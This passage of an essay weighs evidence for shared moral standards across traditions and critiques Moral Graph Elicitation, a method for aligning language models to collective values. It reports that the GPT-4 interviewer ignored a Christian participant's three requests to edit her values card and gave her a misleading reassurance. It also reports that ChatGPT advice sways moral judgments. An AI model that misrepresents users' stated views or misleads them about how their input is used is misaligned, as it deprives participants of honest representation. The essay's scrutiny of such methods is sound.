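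Chinese reformers could also appeal to their own tradition. According to The New York Review of Books, some pointed out that foot-binding was unknown in Confucius's time. The practice also conflicted with the Confucian duty to keep one's body whole, which mattered so much to Cengzi, because parents who bound their daughter's feet damaged a body she had a duty to preserve. A missionary and a Confucian could thus both condemn foot-binding for different reasons.

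Kang's memorandum relies heavily on ridicule, though, which is a worse reason than the girls' pain. This puzzled Appiah, who says in *How Moral Revolutions Happen*, a talk about his book, that he could think of many better reasons not to hurt little girls. The political theorist Sharon Krause (2011) objects in *"The Honor Code" by Kwame Anthony Appiah* that Kang's argument shows more concern for reputation than for honour, since people of honour also want to live up to a principle.

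A country's reputation depends on whose opinion counts, and in 1898 this had a lot to do with power. Britain had beaten China in the Opium Wars, and Japan had beaten it in 1895. If China had been the stronger country, English reformers might have worried more about what the Chinese thought of corsets. Kang's argument didn't win over the court either. The Empress Dowager Cixi crushed the reform movement that year, and Kang fled to Japan. Her government issued an edict against foot-binding in 1902, when it was weak and trying to survive. But power can't be the whole explanation, because the Manchus failed to end foot-binding in 1665, when they had far more power over Chinese families than any missionary had in 1895.

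Mackie thinks foot-binding was a convention, like driving on the left. Parents who thought it useless still did it, because a daughter with natural feet might never marry. In 1874, the missionaries' converts promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so families who gave up the practice could marry among themselves. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

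Mackie uses a diagram to show why such pledges can work suddenly. In an example with invented numbers, a hundred families marry among themselves, all bind their daughters' feet, and each start at zero points. A family that stops alone falls to minus thirty, so none has reason to do it. But it gains a point for every other family that stops, because its daughters have more possible husbands. A family that keeps binding gains a fifth of a point for each family that stops, because it has less competition. If about thirty stop together, they do no worse than before, and once thirty-eight have stopped, the rest would do better to join them.

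If campaigners persuade everyone that natural feet are ten points better than they had thought and bound feet ten points worse, the tipping point falls from thirty-eight families to thirteen. If thirty have already pledged, the others will soon follow. This explains how opinion could change for years with little visible effect before the practice collapsed.

The anthropologist Hill Gates, whose unpublished work Mackie discusses in a footnote, doubts that the societies campaigning against foot-binding had much influence outside the cities and the elite. Hardly any people in her survey remembered hearing campaigners. She found that foot-binding was more common where girls could do useful work sitting down, such as making textiles at home, and she argues that it declined when cheap factory goods replaced what they made. Mackie replies that the example of the elite could have reached villages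 indirectly, and that a labour explanation is compatible with his own. If Gates is right about the villages, many parents there stopped binding their daughters' feet without hearing an argument about values.

### Was it a judgment of wisdom?

On Mackie's account, most parents didn't need to change what they valued. They wanted their daughters to marry well both before and after footbinding ended, and they gave it up because other families were doing so. In the moral graph's terms, the neighbours' behaviour was part of the context. In 1889, a mother who chose natural feet for her daughter risked leaving her unmarried, but by 1919 that risk was very small.

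A convention can also hide what people think. Mackie cites a 1980 survey of Somali students about female genital cutting, which he believes is a similar convention. Sixty per cent of the women and 58 per cent of the men wanted to abolish it, but 66 per cent of the women and half of the men planned it for their own daughters. If Chinese parents were in the same position in 1890, a vote might have shown their judgment better than their behaviour did.

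Judgment still mattered, because a convention explains why people change together but not why they change in one direction. Campaigners had to persuade enough families that natural feet were better, and they could appeal to concerns that parents in almost any tradition share, such as whether a child is in pain or can walk. In the late 1990s, Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had made similar pledges to give up female genital cutting. The villagers had discussed it for some time before pledging, and the reformers who worked with them had never heard of his theory.

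Foot-binding therefore provides some evidence of a shared standard, mostly about health and suffering, but much less evidence that people of different traditions can rank two values when neither causes an obvious injury.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

On 10 December 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because the declaration included a right to change one's religion. Pakistan's foreign minister, Zafrulla Khan, defended that right by citing the Qur'an. The Catholic bishops later made a similar argument from the Gospel.

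The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the best-known explanation of how people with such different beliefs could agree. In the version V. Bradley Lewis quotes, they could agree on the rights "provided no one asks us why". Maritain was certain that his own justification for these rights was the only sound one, but he knew that other people were just as certain of theirs.

Maritain was describing discussions at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, which had surveyed thinkers about human rights. The historian Samuel Moyn says in *On the champions of human rights* that Maritain wasn't directly involved in making the Universal Declaration. Jacques Havet, who ran the survey, claimed in a passage reprinted by UNESCO that the replies reflected nearly all the world's national groups and ideologies. But the anthropologist Mark Goodale, who searched the archives, concludes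 in *Letters to the Contrary* that the survey can't show that human rights are universal. UNESCO's 1949 book contained thirty replies. Goodale found 22 more, along with several refusals, including one from a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union who thought the time for general resolutions about liberty had passed.

One reply the book omitted became the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). Its main author, Melville Herskovits, argued that people absorb their culture's values so gradually that they hardly notice, that science has no method for ranking cultures, and that values are relative to the culture they come from. He concluded that a declaration based on Western values would fit people from other cultures badly. The statement also noted that Western powers had justified colonial rule by calling other peoples backward, and that some Americans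 who declared their love of liberty had owned slaves.

The statement's historical warning is stronger than its argument about values. Even if nobody can rank cultures scientifically, it doesn't follow that we should respect them all. Respect for cultures is itself a value, and by the statement's own reasoning it must belong to some culture. Its proposed worldwide standard is that people are free when they live as their society defines freedom. A slave could then count as free if the slaveholders' society said so. The anthropologists noticed part of this problem and suggested that people living under an oppressive government could call on their culture's deeper values, much as Walzer's Amos did. They also took the worldwide welcome for the Atlantic Charter, the Allies' 1941 statement of war aims, as evidence that very different peoples understand freedom and want it. This suggests more common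 ground than one would expect from their principle of relativity. In 1999 the members of the American Anthropological Association adopted the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*, which set out a basis for the association's own work on human rights.

The anthropologists had predicted that a narrowly Western declaration wouldn't convince Indonesians, Africans, Indians or Chinese. Most Africans and many Asians were still under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote on it. In 1955, however, 29 African and Asian governments met at Bandung in Indonesia. In their final statement, they took note of the Universal Declaration as a common standard for all peoples and used the language of human rights to condemn colonialism. This is better evidence of wide acceptance than the 1948 vote, although the governments had their own interests and some treated their citizens badly.

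### Can people share a right without sharing a reason?

MacIntyre learned much from Maritain but thought he was wrong about human rights. In *After Virtue* he argues that they don't exist, and that belief in them "is one with belief in witches and in unicorns". He holds that every attempt to justify such rights has failed, and that no language had an expression for "a right" in the modern sense until near the end of the Middle Ages. This put him at odds with the Church he later joined, whose bishops had already grounded their teaching on religious freedom in such a right.

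MacIntyre's point about language is weaker than his demand for reasons, since people can discover something before they have a word for it. His demand for reasons is a problem for Maritain, because people who agree on a right but not on what it is for may disagree about what it requires. But the agreement can still be worth having, since two people don't need the same theory of human dignity to stop a policeman from beating a prisoner. MacIntyre can also condemn the beating as unjust without mentioning rights.

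Taylor (1996) defends a view close to Maritain's in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, a paper for a workshop in Bangkok. He hopes for an overlapping consensus, in Rawls's sense, among the world's civilisations. He distinguishes three things that Westerners tend to treat as one: norms of conduct, the legal forms that protect them, and the philosophy that justifies them. Many societies condemn killing, for example, but a "right to life" also makes the protection almost a possession of the person protected, who can help enforce it and in principle give it up.

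This difference can matter in practice. A Buddhist and a liberal might both accept the rule against killing but disagree about whether a dying patient may ask a doctor for a lethal drug. The liberal may allow it if she thinks of life as a right that its owner can waive. The Buddhist, who accepts the rule because he rejects violence, may not.

Taylor takes seriously critics such as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, who thought that Western rights put the individual before the community. Some societies might adopt only the legal forms or only the philosophy, though Taylor suspects that both will need changes. He also doubts that any name for the value that human rights protect would suit everyone. "Dignity" may be too Western, and "well-being" is too vague. He doesn't think this matters, because a consensus needs only norms of conduct, which each tradition can justify by its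 own deeper values.

A moral graph can't avoid the difficulty this way, because it asks people to agree about the values themselves.

### Reasons, agreement and power

Of the three cases, religious liberty is the best evidence that a shared standard helped change a tradition's values. Catholics and liberals both believed that force can't produce real faith, and Catholics changed their teaching even where this meant losing a privilege. The campaign against foot-binding also appealed to shared standards, but nobody can say how many families stopped because they accepted its arguments and how many stopped because their neighbours had or because they no longer needed their daughters' work at home.

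The Universal Declaration shows that people can agree without a shared justification. Some of its supporters did share reasons for particular rights, but the vote didn't require them to. The Declaration also can't show how far power shaped the agreement, because the states that had won the war dominated the United Nations, and many of the people they ruled had no vote. Kang's appeal to national honour raises the same problem. He may have been ashamed because he had come to see a cruelty, or because stronger countries were laughing at China, and his memorandum proposes the same remedy for both.

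## Whether the definition of "wiser" already takes a side

Catholic bishops and Chinese reformers argued in their own words, but in the trial GPT-4 interviewed the participants, turned what they said into values cards, and then wrote the stories that raters judged. This process could therefore help or hurt a tradition before anyone voted. Klingefjord and colleagues published one interview in full, with the participant whose first answer their software had rated the most ideological of all the answers to the abortion question.

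### A Christian talks to the interviewer

The participant, a Christian woman, wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want. She said that life is sacred to God, that the baby has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. The interviewer replied that she seemed to value life as sacred, and asked for a personal story about a decision based on this value. She answered by citing the commandment not to kill, and said God had never made an exception for babies.

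When the interviewer asked again, the woman said she had once thought she was pregnant. She was in college and already a Christian, but she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Since then she had matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. The interviewer took this to mean that she valued maturing and reflecting. The woman added that she now thinks about how others would feel, and that at the time she had been scared and hadn't fully considered the outcome. She said that to stay on the right path she needed to look to the Bible, which guides Christians in "just about any circumstance".

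The interviewer then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, the consequences of not adhering to them, and situations where they guide decisions. The interviewer asked whether the card was accurate and what she would change.

She replied that it was exactly right, as long as the person was a Christian. She believed that Jesus is the only way to God, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The interviewer answered that the card was specific to her personal values and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone, and asked whether she would accept it on that basis. She said no, because she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false god. The interviewer explained that the aim was to learn how ChatGPT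 should deal with her specifically, and asked again. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she wrote. The interviewer thanked her for submitting her value, and the card did not change.

Participants can edit their cards until they are satisfied, which is the best answer to the suspicion that the interviewer shapes what they say. But this woman asked for the same change three times and didn't get it. The Meaning Alignment Institute had worried in its design document that the interviewer might "lead the witness". Edelman and colleagues criticise some rival methods because they don't distinguish between preferences people would report themselves and a model's suggestions that they merely accept. One interview can't show how often this happened in the trial, but it shows that participants didn't always get the edits they asked for.

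The interviewer's reassurance was also misleading, because the participant's card went into a common pool and the researchers wanted one model for everyone. Taken literally, the card would have that model help a Muslim adhere to Islam, which she had refused to support.

The interviewee made a claim about which religion is true, and the interviewer recorded it as a fact about her. MacIntyre thinks liberal societies treat convictions as preferences in much the same way. The interviewer was being polite, but the principle that everybody should get help in living by their own faith is itself a moral view, and she had rejected it.

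Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that no shared model can satisfy such a wish, since a Muslim participant might ask with equal conviction that ChatGPT encourage only Muslims. Treating both alike is even-handed, and a company with users of every religion probably has no better rule. This supports a rule about how ChatGPT treats believers, much like the rule about governments that the Catholic bishops accepted in 1965, but it doesn't justify changing what the woman told the interviewer she valued. The interviewer could have written her condition on the card and let the raters reject it.

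Language models may generally lean this way. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) tested 20 newer models on 807 questions about health, money, faith and other parts of life. They argue that the models default to "procedural secularism", which avoids theological commitments, puts individual autonomy and well-being first, and relies on the language of therapy or consensus. This description also fits the interviewer fairly well.

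Their scores are weaker evidence. An AI judge playing a Christian expert scored the models about 17 points out of 100 lower than a judge using general criteria did, and 31 points lower on faith. But answers usually lose points when a judge starts looking for something nobody asked the model to include. The lead authors also work for Gloo, a Christian technology company with an interest in the result.

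### The card that rose above hers

The woman's card, "Religious Adherence", ended up in a branch of the moral graph on religion, where the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that card, ChatGPT would consider each user's conscience and personal relationship with their faith. Klingefjord and colleagues count this result in the method's favour because they think the winning card is less ideological than hers. They add that most participants whose cards lost endorsed the winners, but they don't say whether she did.

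Edelman and colleagues describe the results in similar terms. They say that people who first wanted ChatGPT to advise against an abortion because of the Bible turned out, on reflection, to pay attention to trusted mentors and to a personal relationship with faith and conscience. That may be true of some of them, but the woman in the published interview mentioned neither mentors nor conscience.

Many Christians would welcome the winning card. Evangelicals often speak of a personal relationship, though they usually mean one with Christ, not with their own faith. Catholics teach that people must follow their conscience. But John Henry Newman, an English convert to Catholicism, complained in 1875 that people had begun to use "conscience" to mean a right to please themselves, when it had once meant the voice of God. Two raters could therefore vote for the same card even if one thinks a girl who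 consults her conscience is trying to find out what God commands and the other thinks she is finding out what she herself wants.

### A grammar can leave things out

The best general defence of the method is that its definition of a value is formal. Edelman and colleagues compare the definition to a grammar. They openly take a stance on what kind of thing a value is, which they distinguish from a moral theory such as utilitarianism, and they leave the content of the values to participants.

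The interview partly supports them. "Signs that the person is drawing closer to Christ" would fit on a values card, because a Christian can attend to it when giving advice and would cherish it for its own sake. So in her case, the interviewer took a side that the definition didn't require.

Still, a form can shape the answers people give. A tax form with a box for "your income" allows any amount, but it assumes that money belongs to individuals rather than households. The values card assumes that a value shows up in what a person pays attention to, and that the person sees paying this attention as part of living well. This suits Aristotle and Confucius, who wanted to train people to notice what a situation calls for. It suits commandments less well. A Jew who avoids pork because God forbade it may not think this takes any special attention, and the law binds him whether he notices it or not.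 If the format takes a side, that side is closer to Aristotle's view than to the view that morality is mainly a matter of law.

### What counts as ideological

Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. Their interviewer tries to find the values behind such statements, including slogans like "Defund the Police".

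The Christian woman's first answer hardly fits this definition, since she was telling a girl what to do, not proposing a law. But the researchers also had a language model score first answers from 1 to 5 on a broader test. An answer counted as ideological if it echoed political slogans, passed strong moral judgment on other people's lives, or tried to persuade the reader. The researchers used these scores to analyse the results, not to exclude anyone, but the test still shows what they hoped to avoid. Amos would have scored badly, because he condemned how the merchants lived and wanted people to listen. A follower of MacIntyre could add that "people should be free to live as they choose" can justify a social order as well as a sermon can, although people in liberal societies seldom hear it as ideology.

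The researchers reply, reasonably, that slogans are poor evidence of what people care about. In their example, one person may favour organisations without bosses because they want to hear out the powerless, another because they think large hierarchies are inefficient, and a third because of peer pressure. The interviewer asks the same kinds of questions about slogans from the left and the right.

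The questions seem to preserve one side's position better than the other's, though. Klingefjord and colleagues list some criteria that came from participants. One, which they match with the slogan "Pro-choice", is whether ChatGPT can encourage the person to make their own choice without imposing any other agenda. Another, matched with a rule to follow the word of a religious leader, is whether ChatGPT can help the person find people with more wisdom and life experience. The first is still recognisably pro-choice, but the second leaves out both the religion and the leader's authority. A Catholic who sends the girl to a priest may want her to make a confession, which a wise friend can't hear. These are only illustrations, but the researchers chose them to show the method working.

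The Meaning Alignment Institute explained such translations in its October 2023 report by arguing that religious rules often exist to honour or protect more universal underlying values. The woman in the interview seems to have held a different theory, that people should keep religious rules because God gave them. In a footnote, the institute conceded that a rule doesn't always have an underlying value, and said that the interviewer then tends to find something else that matters to the person.

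The Meaning Alignment Institute's design document also describes the interview as a way to filter out "collective goals", since the method is for finding answers that everyone can accept, not for deciding which group should lose. The limit is sensible because a majority could otherwise use the vote against a minority. But Aristotle and Aquinas thought the members of a city or church share its good and reason about it together. A woman who wants her parish to survive has a collective goal, and she needn't want any other group to lose.

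### Which disagreements reach the raters

The definition of "wiser" also excludes shifts in focus, in which a person decides that some other good matters. Disputes between traditions are often about which goods matter most. When Augustine became a Christian, he gave up a successful career teaching rhetoric. His pagan colleagues might have said that he had only started to care about something else. Augustine thought he had always been looking for God, but in the wrong places, so he saw the change as a gain in wisdom. Whether a change counts as a gain in wisdom or a shift in focus can therefore depend on the tradition of the person judging it.

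In the trial, GPT-4 chose which cards to pair before raters saw them, and then had to name what both cards were really about. This assumes that the two values have a common subject, and a language model told to find one will nearly always do so. Raters could reject the result, but they could not compare values that GPT-4 had not paired.

Klingefjord and colleagues think many conflicts are illusory because people have different contexts in mind. A single person and someone with a family of twelve may value different things just because they live differently. This is often true, and attaching a context to each arrow keeps both discipline and curiosity in the graph. But some people believe a value has authority in every context, as the woman in the interview believed of the Bible. Limiting "Religious Adherence" to conversations with religious users keeps her card in the graph but disregards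 that belief.

When two values still conflict and no third value can balance them, the researchers leave the pair out of the graph. They report doing this about 4 per cent of the time, counting only pairs that had passed the earlier steps. The graph then makes no recommendation and allows the model some discretion, which is fairer to the losing side than letting a narrow majority decide. But the model still has to reply to the parent or the pregnant girl, and its reply will reflect whatever it learned elsewhere, so its advice may not be neutral even though the graph is.

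### What discipline and curiosity are for

Discipline and curiosity did get an arrow, and GPT-4 took the pair to be about achievement and personal growth. It isn't clear that people from other traditions would accept this.

An Aristotelian would like the part about astronomy. Aristotle's *Metaphysics* opens with the claim that all people by nature desire to know, and he thought philosophy began when people wondered about things such as the moon and the stars. But in the story, curiosity is good because it leads to growth and achievement, whereas Aristotle thought some knowledge was worth having for its own sake. He would also doubt that curiosity could replace discipline for a ten-year-old boy, because he argues in the *Politics* that children need training in good habits before they can be taught by reasoning. He also remarks there that learning is painful, so the narrator's exhaustion wouldn't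 have surprised him.

Aquinas would have objected to the card's title, because he and Augustine used the Latin word for curiosity as the name of a vice, a disordered appetite for knowledge. Aquinas called the well-governed desire to know studiousness. The card format helps here, because a Thomist can ignore the title and read the list. He could be glad when a pupil's eyes light up with interest, but he would be more doubtful about guiding pupils towards their passions, because he thinks passions themselves need guidance.

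Personal growth would sound familiar to a Confucian, since Confucians put self-cultivation at the centre of a good life. But they see the person who grows as first of all a son or younger brother. In the *Analects*, Confucius tells the young to be dutiful at home and respectful outside it, and to study texts if they have energy left over. He also says he set his heart on learning at fifteen, and at seventy could follow his heart's desires without overstepping what was right. This suggests that a boy would need decades of self-cultivation before he could safely follow his passions.

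A liberal parent can accept the story almost as it stands. Mill compared human nature to a tree that needs to grow on all sides, which is close to what the story means by personal growth. But she might still want to keep discipline, because a boy who can't make himself do dull work will have fewer kinds of life to choose from.

Raters from different traditions might still all vote for curiosity when a child has lost all motivation, each taking "growth" to mean something different. People often agree in this way, as governments did on human rights. But the transition story gives one reason for the change, and raters must judge whether the narrator who accepted it became wiser. A Confucian who agrees with the conclusion but not the reason has no good way to vote. If he votes yes, the arrow will look like support for a view of discipline that he doesn't hold.

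### Taylor's test

Klingefjord and colleagues take their idea of a gain from Taylor, so it is fair to compare their stories with his. Taylor grants that his clearest cases, such as those of Joe and Pete, are biographical. A friend who tells Joe that he is confused about Anne succeeds only if Joe agrees. Joe might disagree, and the friend would then have to reconsider.

In a transition story, GPT-4 generates both the narrator's mistake and the narrator's admission of it. The narrator is fictional and can't dispute the mistake, so raters are judging the correction of an error that no real person made. The researchers acknowledge that the stories may carry GPT-4's biases and that they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people.

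An invented story can still teach readers about their own misjudgments, as Jane Austen's Emma can. The software also shows raters stories close to their own concerns, so a rater who values discipline may recognise herself in the narrator and realise that she had wanted something else. That would be the kind of reasoning Taylor describes. But her "yes" counts the same as that of a rater who has never cared about either value and just finds the story believable.

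Taylor also requires that nobody can tell an equally plausible story about the reverse change. For this pair, it isn't hard to write one. A girl who loves the stars starts six notebooks of charts but never finishes any. Her grandfather makes her complete one, a page every evening, even when she is bored. By spring she has a map of the sky and has noticed things she missed when she drew only what interested her. She concludes that discipline gave her what she had hoped to get from curiosity. If this story is as plausible as the original, then by Taylor's test neither change is a gain in general.

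The Meaning Alignment Institute mentions that the researchers dropped two pairs of values with arrows in both directions, so GPT-4 may have written some stories both ways. But the published accounts don't describe a rule that raters should see a story for each change and one for its reverse, told equally well.

The researchers hope to eventually replace the invented stories with changes that participants describe in their own interviews. This would bring the method much closer to Taylor's account. The Christian woman had already described such a change. In college she was frightened and thinking mostly of herself. She later came to believe she had neglected other people's feelings and the consequences of what she would have done, and that she should look to the Bible for guidance. Taylor counts recovering a neglected consideration as one way people correct their errors.

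Raters might not have agreed that she became wiser, and another woman could describe the opposite change. But she had moved from relying on her own judgment towards obedience, while the graph put a card about personal conscience above hers. The interviewer summarised her story as a sign that she valued maturing and reflecting, and none of the story appears on her card.

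## What agreement among raters shows, and what would test it

The interviewer served the Christian woman badly, but most participants liked the process, and raters mostly agreed about which values were wiser. If the raters agreed because people can recognise a gain in wisdom whatever their tradition, MacIntyre's doubts matter much less for this method. But they might also have agreed because they were all Americans, because they found the stories persuasive, or because they never saw the hardest disagreements.

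### What the trial found

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 per cent of the 500 Americans in the trial got as far as a values card, and that the median participant finished in 15 minutes. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The graph also had one small cycle. In a cycle, raters judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C, so none of the three comes out as wisest. The researchers expect cycles when a dispute is really about who wins and who loses, and they ignored the arrows in this cycle when they ranked the values. They also left out the conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4 per cent of the time.

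According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report, Republicans and Democrats submitted slightly different values but often judged the same third value wiser than their own.

In a survey afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, 70.3 per cent said they learned something about other people's values, and 75.2 per cent gained respect for the other participants. People whose first answers sounded ideological were as likely as others to say that their values and votes expressed what they cared about. The researchers also ran two trials with 300 Americans each on Polis, a website where people write statements and vote on one another's. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher than Polis on every question they compared.

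These are good results for a short online task. But people can be satisfied with a process that doesn't find wiser values, and none of the participants had used a model trained on the graph. The institute expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked.

Each arrow is also based on few votes. Five hundred people judging three stories each would make at most 1,500 judgments, or an average of 15 per arrow. If nine of 15 raters say yes, the share of all Americans who would say yes could plausibly be from 36 to 80 per cent. The general pattern of agreement is therefore better evidence than any single arrow.

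### What 89 per cent of participants agreed to

One result seems to show that people whose values lost came to accept the winners, but the researchers describe it in different ways.

In their main text, Klingefjord and colleagues say that they showed participants their own card with two neighbours from the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and that 89 per cent agreed their card had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, they say that they asked people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and that in 89 per cent of cases they did. The appendix cites the main text for this number, so both passages seem to report the same question. Edelman and colleagues give a third version, in which 89 per cent agreed that both the process and its output were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

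Suppose a father's card is "Inspiring Discipline" and he sees "Igniting Curiosity" above it. He might call this fair because he now thinks curiosity is wiser. Or he might still think discipline is wiser, but call the result fair because most people voted the other way and his vote counted as much as theirs. He would be among the 89 per cent in the main text either way, but the appendix's wording fits him only if he changed his mind.

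He also saw only three of the 85 cards. The card above his may not have been the winner in that part of the graph, so he may never have seen the value he supposedly endorsed. The question also went to all participants, including those whose cards had done well.

The main text is safer to rely on because it describes what participants saw, so the figure is good evidence that people found the procedure even-handed. It would have been evidence of a shared standard if they had said they endorsed the outcome. The researchers could settle the matter by asking participants both whether the procedure was even-handed and whether they endorse the outcome, and reporting the answers of people whose cards lost.

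### Four explanations of the agreement

Perhaps raters agreed because people everywhere can recognise certain mistakes, as almost anyone can see that Joe was confused about Anne. One of the trial's results may support this. In 60 conversations, a participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", at 22 per cent. As more votes came in, its card rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take the rise as a sign that raters can recognise the values of people with relevant experience.

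They may be right, but one would also expect people in a liberal society to favour informed autonomy, so the raters may have agreed because they share a culture. The agreement between Republicans and Democrats doesn't rule this out, since MacIntyre would count most of both as liberals. The researchers balanced the sample by party but not by religion. Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists each make up about 1 per cent of American adults, so a sample of 500 would include about five of each. Most arrows would probably have no votes from any of them.

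The stories may also have persuaded people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) shows how strong such an effect can be. In its experiment, 1,269 people read advice from ChatGPT, with an argument for it, on whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that will otherwise kill five others. They then gave their own judgment. Seventy per cent said that pushing him was right when ChatGPT had advised it, compared with 27 per cent when ChatGPT had advised against it.

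Giving people only a recommendation, without the argument, made no significant difference: the figures were 77 and 23 per cent. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it. Raters in the trial faced no such dilemma, and a story about astronomy doesn't tell anyone what to do, so they may have been harder to sway. But the experiment shows that a large majority can form on either side of a moral question, depending on what people have just read.

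Finally, the process may have removed the difficult conflicts before the vote. According to the October 2023 report, the last step removed only two of the 71 pairs with enough votes for being too contested. Earlier steps may have removed many more, because the interviewer turned slogans and commandments into milder values and GPT-4 chose which pairs to compare. Eighty-five cards make 3,570 possible pairs, and the 100 arrows cover less than 3 per cent of them. Many of the other pairs come from different questions and would be odd to compare, but some may be the ones that divide traditions most.

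The cards may also be broad enough for nearly anyone to accept. In another part of the trial, participants saw a mixture of cards written for all three questions and chose the values that would be wise to apply to their own. They picked 38.2 per cent of the cards written for their own question and 38.3 per cent of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But if a card written about the January 6 riot seems just as useful for a boy who won't do his homework, it may be too general to give much guidance on either.

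These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead us to expect different results from further tests:

| Main reason for the agreement | Raters read a story about the reverse change | Raters come from other traditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared human reason | Most reject it | They agree with the Americans |
| Shared American culture | Most Americans reject it | They often disagree with the Americans |
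| Persuasive stories | Most accept it | They agree with whichever story they read |
| Removal of hard conflicts | Most reject it for the pairs that remain | They agree on those pairs but split on the ones removed |

The trial's data can't separate shared reason from shared culture, because all the participants were in the United States. The data also can't show how much the stories mattered, because Klingefjord and colleagues report no test in which some raters read a story and others read its reverse. The researchers dropped few conflicts at the end, so that step alone is unlikely to explain the agreement. The small number of cycles is weak evidence that raters recognise wisdom, because raters who went along with a language model that consistently favoured the same kinds of change would also produce few cycles.

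### What researchers have done since

In October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a larger graph with 100 questions instead of three and participants from around the world. It estimated that paying the participants and running the language model would cost $50,000. But the institute's later list of projects describes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph", and *Wise AI*, a funding proposal by Klingefjord, describes the next step as generating synthetic data from theories of moral learning. A language model produces synthetic data, so no participants have to vote.

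In 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model trained this way. According to its description, a series of prompts was used to work out what to attend to in each user's situation and then write a suitable reply. The model may give good advice, but we can't learn from it whether people in Nigeria and California would agree about what is wise. The posts listed on the institute's blog through February 2026 include no announcement of a second graph built from people's votes.

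OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the company's existing rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules they disagreed with. However, people can agree on how a chatbot should behave and still disagree about how to live.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found much more disagreement. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as one from a user struggling with a loss. Some answers were more religious or traditional and others more secular, while some put security first and others self-expression. In every country, many people favored each kind of answer.

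This makes it harder to say that raters agreed because they were all Americans, since Americans disagree a good deal. But Zhang and colleagues asked people which answer they preferred, while the trial's raters judged whether someone had become wiser. A person who wants a secular reply for themselves might still think that a grieving believer is wise to pray. Asking about wisdom may reveal agreement that asking about preferences misses, as the institute hopes, or the stories may have produced the agreement.

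Two other projects also asked different questions. *PLURAL* (2026) showed people in India, Brazil and Japan two answers to the same prompt and asked which was more typical of values commonly held in their country. This measures what people think their neighbours value, and a reformer like Amos could answer correctly while thinking his neighbours were wrong. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) asked 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia, and 205 in China, to choose between AI systems with different traits.

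Running the trial in more countries would require translation and might also require another way to recruit participants. *PLURAL* couldn't recruit enough people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe through Prolific, the recruitment website the original trial also used. Scores from different countries may also be hard to compare. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, Chinese participants scored higher than Americans on a measure of wise reasoning, 4.02 against 3.67, but statistical checks only partly supported comparing the two averages. The same study offers some support for the trial's design, because people reasoned slightly more wisely about other people's conflicts than about their own.

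### Tell the story in both directions

The easiest useful test would check for the asymmetry that Taylor requires. Researchers would randomly assign raters to read either the story about moving from discipline to curiosity or one about moving from curiosity to discipline. The second story could be the one about the girl whose grandfather makes her finish her star chart. A third group would see only the two cards and say which value is wiser when motivation is an issue.

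Suppose 70 per cent of raters think the narrator who moves to curiosity became wiser. If only 25 per cent think the same of the girl who moves to discipline, the direction of the change matters to them, and the arrow has some support. If 70 per cent think she became wiser too, the arrow depends on which story GPT-4 happened to write.

The raters wouldn't necessarily have been gullible in that case, because the narrator and the girl may both have learned something, since one had too much routine and the other too little. But then the graph should have no arrow between the two values unless someone can find a narrower context for each.

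The two stories would need to be equally good. Researchers could have several people write each version and ask a separate group to rate how believable they are. They should also test many pairs of values, because discipline and curiosity may be unusually easy to reverse. Even a clear result wouldn't rule out cultural influence, because Americans might reject the reverse story for reasons specific to their culture.

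### Count each tradition's votes separately

To find out whether culture explains the agreement, researchers would have to recruit enough people from several traditions and report their votes separately. The following numbers are invented. A thousand raters judge the move from discipline to curiosity, 700 of them from tradition A and 300 from tradition B:

| Invented votes | Raters | Became wiser | Became less wise | Unsure, or a shift in focus |
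|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition A | 700 | 560 | 70 | 70 |
| Tradition B | 300 | 60 | 210 | 30 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 620 | 280 | 100 |

Across both traditions, 62 per cent of raters say that the narrator became wiser, so a majority rule produces an arrow towards curiosity. But 70 per cent of raters from tradition B think the narrator became less wise. Someone who saw only the total would think that most people agreed and a minority had doubts, when the two traditions reached opposite verdicts.

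If the sample had included 300 people from A and 700 from B, with the same opinions in each group, 380 would have said wiser and 520 less wise. The majority would then have favoured discipline.

The stricter rule in the October 2023 report would probably drop this arrow, since 28 per cent is a substantial minority. But the rule wouldn't protect a small tradition. With 900 people from A and 100 from B, 74 per cent would answer "wiser" and only 16 per cent "less wise", so the arrow might well be kept.

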